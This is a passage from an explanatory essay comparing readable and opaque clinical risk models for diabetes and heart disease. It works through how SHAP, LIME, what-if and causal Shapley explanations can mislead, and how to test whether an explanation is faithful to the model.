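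| | Weight for BMI | Weight for waist |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 1.4 | −0.4 |

A clinician who saw only model C might conclude that a large waist protects against diabetes. The model's weight for waist size describes the calculation faithfully but is a poor guide to the data. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours model B here. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, recommend this kind of penalty especially for correlated inputs, but describe its pull towards zero as a statement of ignorance. The penalty makes the weights more stable but doesn't show which measurement matters medically.

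Both problems appear in *Estimation of Cardiometabolic Risk in Turkish Adolescents Using Different Anthropometric Techniques*. Its logistic regression included several closely related body measures, but only the visceral adiposity index was statistically significant, which could suggest that the others don't matter. The formula for this index includes triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, which also counted towards the outcome. The regression is easy to read, but it doesn't show this overlap. When the researchers removed blood fats from the outcome, the index's AUC fell from 0.747 to roughly 0.6.

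Rudin accepts that correlated inputs make models unstable and that small changes in the data can completely change a decision tree. She sees this as an advantage, since experts can choose the most sensible of several equally accurate models. That is reasonable for prediction, but the chosen model may seem plausible because experts selected it for that reason, so clinicians should not treat its plausibility as independent confirmation of medical knowledge.

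### How much accuracy is at stake

*Machine Learning with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification* (Kung, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for identifying people whom a doctor had already diagnosed with diabetes, using a US telephone survey of nearly 180,000 adults aged 35 or over. On held-out respondents from the 2023 survey, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.811 and logistic regression 0.808. Given 1,000 pairs, each with one person who has diabetes and one who doesn't, boosted trees would rank about three more pairs correctly than logistic regression.

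That comparison used a single year's survey. The researchers tested only the boosted trees on the 2024 survey, where the AUC was 0.804. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared models of past heart attacks more strictly. They trained ten models on the 2022 edition of the same survey and tested them, unchanged, on 430,755 people from 2023. This is a form of external validation (testing a finished model on patients from another place or time).

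The table also gives the calibration slope. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| Model | Diabetes (Kung and colleagues): AUC | Slope | Heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues): AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.838 | 0.93 |
| Single decision tree | 0.78 | 0.99 | not tested | |
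| Explainable boosting machine | not tested | | 0.840 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.837 | 1.19 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.840 | 1.00 |

All ten heart attack models scored between 0.837 and 0.841. TabICL, a large neural network that other researchers had already trained to work with tables, scored highest. In an earlier test on 88,413 people, TabICL took 1,154 seconds to make its predictions, while the explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds.

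The choice of inputs mattered more than ten times as much. Removing two inputs, a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. Both can follow from heart disease. Adding healthcare use and other illnesses raised the AUC of Kung and colleagues' boosted trees from 0.743 to 0.811, though these inputs may partly be consequences of a diabetes diagnosis.

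Calibration also depended more on a training decision than on the type of model. Many developers give each case of a rare disease extra weight during training, which inflates predicted risks as oversampling does, even in a readable model. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this, the predictions were wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. The calibration slopes stayed close to 1, because a slope measures the spread of the predictions and not whether they are too high overall. Without the extra weight, the average error was 0.3 points for the explainable boosting machine and 0.2 for CatBoost, an opaque boosted model.

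Smaller studies find larger differences, in both directions:

- *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* used five markers from 738 cancer patients. On external patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.830 and XGBoost 0.792. Ensembles of trees had scored 0.98 or more on the training data, a sign that they had partly memorised it.
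- In *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors*, a study of people with both poor lung function and depression, XGBoost led by 0.844 to 0.753 in training. In the test group it scored 0.658, against 0.665 for logistic regression.
- *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk* predicted which patients with diabetes would return to hospital. XGBoost reached 0.68 and logistic regression 0.63.
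- *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) reports 0.94 for XGBoost and 0.91 for a readable score.

*Study on risk factors of impaired fasting glucose* reports the clearest advantage for an opaque model on a glucose outcome, though it used four inputs and only internal validation. XGBoost scored 0.739, logistic regression 0.680 and a decision tree 0.648. But naive Bayes, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, scored 0.729. The logistic regression had probably missed a nonlinear relationship that another readable model could have captured.

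Reviews also offer limited support for complex models. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) cites a 2019 systematic review that found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, which covers patients with type 2 diabetes, describes the gains from machine learning as modest, inconsistent and rarely supported by external validation. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of 47 studies of type 2 diabetes, is more favourable to boosted trees, partly because they handle missing values and work well with SHAP.

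### Eight inputs or hundreds

When there are only eight inputs, a developer should normally start with a readable model. A diabetes specialist can examine its eight curves and few heat maps in an afternoon. Complex models can also easily memorise noise in small datasets such as the Pima file. An opaque boosted model is still worth fitting as a check. If it does clearly better on new patients, the developer can look for a curve or combination of inputs missing from the readable model, and should choose the boosted model only if the gap remains and is large enough to change decisions.

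Many developers go straight to an opaque model. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Diabetes Prediction*, Hussain (2026) tested eight methods on 100,000 records. Tree ensembles were the most accurate, and Hussain explained them with SHAP and LIME. In the explanations, the most influential inputs were HbA1c, glucose, BMI and age, and accuracy stayed high with fewer inputs. A model with so few inputs could probably be printed as a chart, although HbA1c and glucose are also used to define diabetes.

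A readable model has less of an advantage when it has hundreds of inputs. Caruana and colleagues also used one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Its AUC on patients from the following year was 0.783, against 0.784 for boosted trees and 0.752 for logistic regression. But no expert could check every graph, and a pattern like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among thousands of minor terms.

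The model can still list the largest contributions for each patient. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four were the numbers of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they added 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. A doctor could easily mistake them for four separate reasons, although they count many of the same stays.

Opaque models are practical at this scale because they find curved relationships and combinations of inputs without anyone specifying them. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* reports that a penalised regression performed about as well as XGBoost on a large set of health records. It still adopts XGBoost, citing its handling of missing values and combinations of inputs, and the availability of SHAP explanations for individual patients. The last reason is weak, since a regression already gives each input's exact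 contribution to its log-odds, while a boosted model needs a separate method to divide its prediction among the inputs.

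## Computing an explanation: SHAP, LIME and what-if changes

A developer who keeps an opaque model still has to tell a clinician why it gives one patient a risk of 50%. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around the patient, and a what-if explanation reports a change to the inputs that would change the output. All three depend on choices that rarely appear on the clinician's screen, and a different choice can change which input looks most important.

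The invented formula for glucose and BMI shows how this happens.

### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In a risk model, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's prediction and the prediction for a reference, such as a woman whose values are all normal.

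To divide this difference, one starts with the reference values and replaces them with the patient's values one input at a time, noting how much each replacement changes the output. The changes depend on the order of the replacements, so the rule averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1 / N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, N is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all N! possible orders. In each order, S is the set of inputs replaced before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values.

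The all-normal reference has log-odds of −3 and the invented patient has log-odds of 0, so there are 3.0 units to divide:

| Order | Glucose adds | BMI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose first, then BMI | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| BMI first, then glucose | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Blood pressure adds 0 wherever it comes in the order, so its share is 0. The formula adds an extra 0.8 when glucose and BMI are both high, which appears only when the second of the two is added. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4 of that 0.8.

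Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions that only this rule meets. Two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares. An input that never changes the output gets a share of zero. If two models are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the last condition suits models in which inputs interact. For example, if a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share, even if one value is far larger than the others.

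The invented patient shows a milder form of this problem. Another model that adds 2.0 for high glucose and 1.0 for high BMI, with nothing extra for the combination, would give her the same risk and the same SHAP values. But for a woman with high glucose and a normal BMI, it would predict 27% instead of the original model's 19.8%. A clinician can't tell from the two SHAP values whether the combination matters. The SHAP software can also report interaction values, which for the original model would be 1.6 for glucose, 0.6 for BMI and 0.8 for the pair.

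SHAP values also depend on the scale used. On the probability scale, the same calculation attributes 28 percentage points to glucose and 17 to BMI, which together make up the rise from 4.7% to 50%. According to the SHAP documentation, the default for an XGBoost classifier is log-odds. A clinician who reads "+2.0" as two percentage points would be badly wrong, so the display should label the scale.

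With eight inputs there are 40,320 orders but only 256 sets of inputs, so a computer can evaluate every set. Each additional input doubles the number of sets, and with 20 inputs there are more than a million. KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, therefore runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the shares from the results. TreeSHAP is a faster version that uses the structure of decision trees.

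### Compared with whom?

The shares can depend as much on the reference data as on the patient's own values. The next table shows the shares for the same 50% prediction against three references. In the last row, the reference data contain equal numbers of women from each of the formula's four groups, and the shares are averages over all these women.

| Reference | Glucose | BMI | Blood pressure | Total |
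|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values normal | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Normal glucose, BMI over 30 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Equal mix of the four groups | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.7 |

All three rows are correct. In a clinic where almost every patient has obesity, the second row reasonably explains why this woman's risk is higher than other patients'. But a doctor who reads the 0 as "weight plays no part" will be wrong, since the formula would give her a risk of 19.8% if her BMI were under 30.

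An input can get a share of 0 in the same way when the reference is an average. For a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, an input's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If a patient's glucose is 160 and the average in the reference data is also 160, glucose gets a share of 0, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that SHAP implicitly compares a patient's prediction with the average prediction. That average may not match any patient's prediction. In the mixed reference group the average log-odds are −1.7, a value the invented formula cannot produce for anyone. A comparison with a recognisable patient, such as a woman with normal results, is easier to understand.

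Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the references in common use, including a set of zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data. Zeros are a poor choice for a diabetes model because nobody has a glucose or BMI of 0. The SHAP documentation suggests a random sample of 100 to 1,000 reference patients. It does not specify which population they should come from, although that is the more important decision for a clinic.

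### Inputs that go together

To work out the output when only some of the patient's values are known, SHAP has to fill in the others. When the reference is a group of patients, SHAP can take the missing values from anyone in the group, which breaks the correlations between inputs, or only from those who share the known values, which keeps the correlations.

An even simpler invented model outputs 1 if BMI is at least 30 and 0 otherwise. Half of all patients have a BMI of at least 30. High blood pressure occurs in 80% of them and in 20% of the rest, so 80% of patients with high blood pressure have a BMI of at least 30. The patient has both high blood pressure and a BMI of at least 30.

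| Known about the patient | Average output, correlations broken | Average output, correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| BMI of at least 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If SHAP breaks the correlations, BMI adds 0.5 in either order and blood pressure adds nothing, so their shares are 0.50 and 0. If SHAP keeps the correlations, BMI adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.35. Blood pressure adds 0.3 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 0.15, although the model does not use blood pressure.

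Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a US national health survey. They trained a linear model to predict whether 25,535 people would die within five years, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. BMI received no credit when the explanation method broke the correlations between inputs, but when the method kept them, BMI received some and the other inputs' shares shrank.

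Chen and colleagues argue that neither choice is right in general. They support breaking correlations when, for example, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know which inputs affected the bank's model. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods. They then set the inputs to their average values, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from the method that breaks correlations, because the other ranking included inputs that had little or no effect on the model.

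They support keeping correlations with an example in which the goal is to find genes. They took real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. SHAP's ranking recovered more of the 40 genes when it kept correlations. This helps a biologist looking for candidates to test, who wants genes that affect the response whether or not the regression used them.

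Kumar and colleagues see serious faults in both choices. Keeping correlations means estimating how the inputs vary together for every possible set of known values, which is a large modelling task in itself. The shares also depend on which columns the developer includes. Suppose the invented file has a second column, "obesity", that always agrees with the BMI cut-off. The predictions stay the same, but with correlations kept, the share of blood pressure falls from 0.15 to 0.10. BMI and obesity get 0.20 each, for a total of 0.40, where BMI alone had 0.35.

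Breaking correlations creates patients who could not exist. If a model uses weight, height and BMI, which is calculated from the other two, SHAP would run it on combinations such as a weight of 50 kg, a height of 1.70 m and a BMI of 34. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's output for them is a poor guide to its output for real patients, but it still affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite a way to exploit this, in which a developer builds a model that discriminates against real people but not against SHAP's artificial ones.

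Breaking correlations is better for a clinician who asks what the model used, because it gives no credit to an input that cannot change the output. It can create impossible patients, but a developer can reduce this problem by removing columns that are calculated from others. Keeping correlations is better for asking what predicts diabetes in the data. It can also reveal an input that stands in for something the model should not use, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations can do that too.

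### What TreeSHAP's settings do

Many developers never make this choice deliberately because they rely on the software's default. TreeSHAP's "interventional" setting breaks correlations between features and needs reference data. Its "tree_path_dependent" setting needs no separate reference data and instead uses the number of training patients who went down each branch of each tree. The default in recent versions, "auto", uses the interventional setting if the developer supplies reference data and the path-dependent one otherwise. Leaving out one argument can therefore change every explanation without any warning to the clinician.

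The path-dependent setting is meant to keep correlations, but it doesn't fully do so. Kumar and colleagues note that trees hold no information about inputs they never use, so in the example with BMI and blood pressure, this setting would give blood pressure 0 instead of 0.15. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) traces the fault to how the algorithm averages the branches, without accounting for how likely each branch is given the known values.

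More seriously, two models with identical predictions can get different explanations. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) both show this with pairs of small trees. The invented formula provides another example. Suppose that among 1,000 training patients, 400 have neither high glucose nor high BMI, 100 have only high glucose, 100 have only high BMI and 400 have both. Two trees can reproduce the formula exactly, one by splitting patients by glucose and then BMI, the other by BMI and then glucose.

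| Setting | Glucose | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits by glucose first | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits by BMI first | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Interventional, either tree | 1.04 | 0.54 |

The order of the splits doesn't change any patient's predicted risk, but it determines whether glucose or BMI appears more important. Real boosted models contain hundreds of trees with splits in many orders, so the differences may partly cancel, but a developer has no reason to assume they will. A developer can avoid the problem by supplying reference data and explicitly choosing the interventional setting.

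In every row the shares add up to 1.58, the difference between the patient's log-odds and the training average. The SHAP software checks this sum by default, which catches programming errors but not an unsuitable reference or setting.

### How LIME works

LIME starts from the patient instead of a reference. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Create artificial patients by varying the real patient's values.
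2. Run the risk model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to those who are more similar to the real patient.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a linear one with few inputs, and report its coefficients.

In the invented example, the artificial patients could be the four combinations of high or normal glucose and high or normal BMI. The patient's own combination could have a weight of 1, the two that differ from it in one input a weight of 1/4 each, and the one that differs in both a weight of 1/16. With these weights, the best linear fit to the log-odds has coefficients of 2.24 for glucose and 1.24 for BMI, compared with SHAP values of 2.0 and 1.0.

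LIME's figures are higher because it gives more weight to patients who resemble her, for whom the extra term for the combination has more effect. The coefficients add up to 3.48, more than the 3.0 difference between her and an all-normal patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes this as a drawback, since a reader cannot check a LIME explanation by adding up its coefficients. It also warns that a linear fit can misrepresent a strongly curved model, and that keeping only a few inputs may leave out something clinically relevant.

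The size of the neighbourhood also matters. If LIME varied the patient's glucose only between 145 and 175 and her BMI only between 31 and 37, every artificial patient would have a risk of 50% and both coefficients would be 0. This would be accurate for that very small neighbourhood but useless to her doctor. By default, LIME's software for tables also sorts each continuous input into four groups by the quartiles of the training data. Each coefficient then describes membership of a group, such as the highest quarter for glucose, and the group boundaries may not match any clinical cut-off.

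LIME creates its artificial patients at random, so running it twice on the same patient can give different coefficients. Patel (2026) measured this on census data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people, running LIME five times per person and KernelSHAP three times. KernelSHAP also varied between runs, but LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent. The two methods didn't use equal amounts of computing, since each LIME run used 5,000 artificial people and each KernelSHAP run used 1,500 sets of inputs with 40 reference people.

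A developer can easily check for this by repeating the explanation with different random seeds. If glucose and BMI swap ranks between runs, the display should not rank one above the other. More artificial patients usually make the result steadier, but they cannot correct a badly chosen neighbourhood.

Patel also tested the effect of grouping ages into bands, as clinics often do. He replaced each age with the midpoint of its band before passing it to the unchanged forest. With three bands containing similar numbers of people, the oldest ran from 44 to 90, so he entered a 45-year-old as 67. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the bands, 45% to 94% had a large change in the SHAP value for age without any change of class, although the ranking of the inputs hardly changed.

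Patel shows that SHAP was explaining the forest's response to a different age, so SHAP did not cause the problem. In a clinic, an attribution for "age" describes the age the model received, which may differ from the age in the chart.

### When the methods disagree

SHAP and LIME calculate different quantities, so some disagreement between them is inevitable. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

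The data scientists compared which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. They didn't expect the numbers themselves to match. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these criteria. Suppose SHAP lists glucose, BMI and age as the top three inputs, all raising a patient's risk, while LIME lists glucose, age and BMI, with glucose and BMI raising the risk but age lowering it. "Feature agreement" is 100% because both lists contain the same inputs. "Rank agreement" is 33% because only glucose has the same place in both. "Sign agreement" is 67% because glucose and BMI have the same direction in both.

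The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, none of them medical. Two were tables, one describing criminal defendants using seven inputs and the other describing loan applicants using 20. The other two contained news articles and photographs. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, the researchers used four methods that measure how a neural network's output responds to tiny changes in its inputs. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, so random variation explains little of what they found.

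For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for a number of individuals. Disagreement was stronger for the loan data, perhaps because its 20 inputs can differ in more ways than the defendant data's seven. It was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 10%. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order), but two other methods had a correlation of only 0.001. The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the data and the pair of methods, so these figures do not carry over directly to a diabetes model with eight inputs.

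In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on. KernelSHAP was their favourite method. The most common reasons for picking a method were its theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Another 23% said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday practice described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 people who responded, seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two said they would try to measure faithfulness. The sample is small, but a third of choices rested on intuition, which is a concern for medicine. A developer who runs several methods and shows the doctor the explanation that makes the most medical sense has selected for plausibility,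 and the doctor will not know about the others.

In one later approach, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This may produce a model that is easier to explain. But the methods could still agree on a misleading explanation, and we can infer little from this agreement about models trained for accuracy alone.

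Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, because each method's assumptions determine which question it answers. They cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy every reasonable requirement, and they ask researchers to report their assumptions with their results. This advice is useful, but it doesn't justify accepting every explanation. Some answers are wrong once a clinic has chosen a specific question, such as "What raised this patient's risk above that of a woman with normal results?"

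*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can mislead. It proves that, for some models and cases, an input that is irrelevant to the prediction gets a larger share of the prediction than a relevant one, and that a relevant input can get a share of 0. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are among risk models, but it does mean that more computing power alone will not make SHAP reliable.

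Agreement between SHAP and LIME is also weak evidence. If an insulin column leaks the outcome, as in the invented file with filled-in values, both methods will probably rank insulin highly because they describe the same model.

### What-if explanations

A what-if explanation shows how the inputs would have to change for the prediction to reach a target, rather than dividing the prediction among the inputs. The developer chooses the target, such as a risk below 25%, and decides which inputs may change. A search then finds the smallest change that reaches the target. Age and family history stay fixed because a patient cannot alter them.

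For the invented patient, lowering BMI from 34 to just under 30 takes the risk from 50% to 20%. Lowering two-hour glucose from 160 to 139 takes it from 50% to 8%. Which change counts as smallest depends on how one compares units of BMI with milligrams of glucose. The two reductions are almost equal in percentage terms, about 12% for BMI and 13% for glucose, so a slightly different scale would change which one the clinician sees. Showing both would be more informative.

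These figures don't follow from the SHAP values. BMI had a share of 1.0, but lowering it reduces the log-odds by 1.4. Kumar and colleagues explain that the effect of changing one input is just one of the quantities the Shapley rule averages. A positive share for BMI also doesn't mean that every reduction would lower the patient's predicted risk. If her BMI fell from 34 to 31, the formula would still give her 50%.

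A what-if explanation is easy to check by entering the new values into the model and reading the result. The 20% is therefore faithful to the formula, but it is not a forecast of what losing weight would do for this woman.

The 20% comes from women whose BMI was already below 30, who may also differ from her in diet, exercise, family history and other ways. Losing weight would not remove all those other differences, so the what-if figure could be too optimistic. The calculation also holds her glucose at 160, but weight loss would probably lower it, which could make the figure too pessimistic. We can't tell from the formula which error is larger.

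The Diabetes Prevention Program, a large US trial, dealt with this question by assigning people at random. Its researchers recruited overweight adults who had raised glucose but not diabetes. They gave one group an intensive programme of diet, exercise and weight loss, another the drug metformin and a third a placebo, then counted new cases of diabetes. Random assignment made the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Fewer people developed diabetes in the lifestyle group than in the placebo group, and the metformin group fell in between.

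The trial measured the effect of offering a whole programme, averaged over everyone assigned to it, including those who lost little weight. The what-if figure describes one woman crossing one threshold, with everything else unchanged. The two can lead to different conclusions. This patient would have to lose about 12% of her weight to get her BMI below 30. If she lost 7%, her BMI would be 31.6, and the formula would show no benefit. A doctor who used it to judge her progress might tell her that her effort had achieved nothing, although the trial supports that kind of effort.

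What-if explanations are still useful for showing how close a patient is to a threshold and whether the model behaves sensibly around it. An accurate label would be "the model would give 20% to a patient with these values and a BMI under 30" rather than "Lose weight to reduce your risk to 20%".

### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers have tried to build cause and effect into the Shapley calculation. The best-known version is do-Shapley, and Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) set out to make it practical in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*. When ordinary SHAP fills in the unknown inputs, it either ignores the known ones or uses every correlation with them. Do-Shapley fills them in with the values they would be expected to take if somebody intervened to set the known ones.

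Parafita and colleagues use salaries as an example. Education affects seniority, and age affects both. Giving a person a degree may raise her seniority but does not change her age. A method that breaks the correlations between these features misses the effect on seniority, while one that keeps them also changes her likely age, because people with degrees differ in age from people without.

The same reasoning applies to BMI and glucose. If BMI affects glucose, glucose does not affect BMI, and nothing else affects both, then setting BMI high also raises the chance of high glucose. BMI therefore gets some of the credit that glucose would otherwise receive. The table uses the same 1,000 invented training patients. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier causal version, keep correlations but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

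| Method | Glucose | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| Correlations kept | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Do-Shapley, BMI affects glucose | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetric, BMI before glucose | 0.48 | 1.10 |

All the methods use the same patient, formula and reference patients. The causal methods rank BMI first because they count its effect through glucose, which is reasonable if the doctor wants to know what is causing the high risk. If glucose were assumed to affect BMI instead, do-Shapley would give glucose 1.25 and BMI 0.33.

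Do-Shapley therefore needs someone to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs affect which. It must also be possible to work out the effects from the data, which it may not be if an unmeasured factor affects several inputs. Earlier versions required a separate formula and separate models for each set of inputs, up to 256 sets for eight inputs. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single model of how the data arise and simulate every intervention in it. They also skip sets that must give the same answer as another set. This makes the calculation easier, but the result still depends on the graph.

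Software can propose a causal graph by testing which inputs remain related once others are held constant. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) applies this approach to the Pima data. Often several graphs fit the same observations, so the software leaves the direction of some links open. Salgado and colleagues treat the links it finds as hypotheses, not confirmed causes. A doctor who sees a causal attribution built on such a graph should also be able to see the graph, because she may know that one of its arrows is wrong.

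## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Explanation methods can contradict each other. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain one positive prediction by a neural network trained on the Pima data. SHAP gave BMI a negative share, meaning that the patient's BMI lowered her predicted risk. Integrated gradients, which adds up the network's responses along a path from reference values to the patient's values, gave BMI a positive share.

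Both charts could be correct, because the two methods may compare her with different references. Before testing an attribution, a developer has to say what its numbers mean, for example that glucose raised this patient's log-odds by 2.0 compared with a woman whose values are all normal. Running the model again can confirm or refute that claim. Researchers often skip this test. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers proposing explanation methods, which found that a third relied entirely on anecdotal evidence.

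### Replacing inputs and watching the output

The simplest test replaces one of the patient's values with a reference value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. If the explanation attributes the largest share of the prediction to glucose, replacing the glucose value should cause the largest fall.

The next table applies the test to the invented patient, who has a glucose of 160, a BMI of 34, a diastolic pressure of 92 and a risk of 50%. The SHAP shares compare her with a woman whose values are all normal.

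| Replaced with a normal value | New risk | Fall in log-odds | SHAP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 8.3% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| BMI | 19.8% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Blood pressure | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Glucose and BMI together | 4.7% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

SHAP ranks the inputs in the same order as changing them one at a time does, but the sizes of the effects differ. The formula adds 0.8 when glucose and BMI are both high, and making either one normal removes the full 0.8, while SHAP assigns half of it to each input. The falls from changing one input at a time therefore add up to 3.8, because they count the 0.8 twice. This difference is not a fault in the explanation, and the sizes match when both inputs change together.

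Suppose another explanation gives 1.4 to glucose, 0.7 to BMI and 0.9 to blood pressure. These shares also add up to 3.0, so they would pass the software's check of the total. A doctor who sees a blood pressure of 92 on the chart would find them plausible. But replacing 92 with 75 leaves the risk at exactly 50%, so the 0.9 is wrong. The explanation also ranks blood pressure above BMI, although of the two only BMI affects the output.

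Researchers usually summarize such comparisons with a score. One such score is the correlation between the shares and the falls, which is 0.995 for the SHAP shares and 0.62 for the explanation that includes blood pressure. A developer who saw only an average of 0.62 over many patients might consider it acceptable. It is safer to list the inputs that never change the output and check that their shares are zero.

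*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind that runs from −1 to 1. It also uses "selectivity", which replaces inputs one after another, starting with the top-ranked one, and scores an explanation higher if the output falls quickly. Chen and colleagues' test on loan applicants worked the same way. With the wrong explanation above, the second step would replace blood pressure and the output would not change.

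Replacing one input at a time can also make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose a model adds 2.0 to the log-odds if either fasting glucose or HbA1c is high, and a patient has both. Replacing either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other still adds the 2.0. Neither would seem to matter in this test, yet SHAP correctly assigns 1.0 to each. When two inputs carry similar information, the developer should also replace them together.

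### Patients who could not exist

Replacing one value while keeping the others fixed can create an unrealistic patient. For example, if the test changes the age of a 45-year-old woman with nine pregnancies to 21, the model's output may drop steeply just because the training data contain no such patient. Age would then appear very important, and an explanation that gave it a small share would score poorly, even if age hardly affects the output for real women like her.

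Replacing insulin with 0 is a bigger problem if the model was trained on the Pima file with its zeros uncorrected. Those zeros stand for missing insulin results, so the test will measure the effect of a missing result instead of the effect of insulin.

These distortions affect some methods more than others. SHAP and LIME also run the model on artificial patients, and Rawal and colleagues argue that a test built on similar artificial patients may favour the methods that share its assumptions. They add that a developer can build a model so that its attributions look harmless.

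A developer can limit the problem by changing related inputs together, such as age and pregnancies, and by taking both replacement values from one real patient. It also helps to report how many of the test's artificial patients fall outside the range of the training data.

### Planting a known rule

Nobody knows the correct explanation of most models in advance, so a developer can test explanation software by writing a model with a known rule and checking whether the software recovers it. The invented formula, for example, has no term for blood pressure, so a method meant to show what the model used should give blood pressure a share of 0.

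*Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (2020) traces the idea of testing explanations against a known ground truth to "gold features", a set of inputs already known to matter most to a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, used them in 2016.

The model itself has to use the rule, and planting the rule in the data does not guarantee that it will, as Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) explain in *OpenXAI*. Suppose a developer generates outcomes from BMI alone, but the artificial patients' waist sizes closely correlate with their BMI. A model trained on these patients may use waist size and still be very accurate. An explanation that names waist size would then be faithful but would fail the test.

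Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid this in OpenXAI, their software package for testing explanations. Its artificial data fall into well-separated groups, each with its own short list of inputs that affect the outcome. Within a group, the inputs are independent of each other, so a model cannot use one in place of another. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible model of such data must follow the rules built into them.

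A trained model may not be as accurate as possible. On the artificial data, the neural network reached 90% accuracy and the logistic regression 82%. Logistic regression has only one weight per input, so it cannot follow a different rule in each group. Building the rule directly into the model avoids this problem. Either way, success on independent inputs is weak evidence of success on patient data, where glucose, BMI, age and blood pressure tend to rise together.

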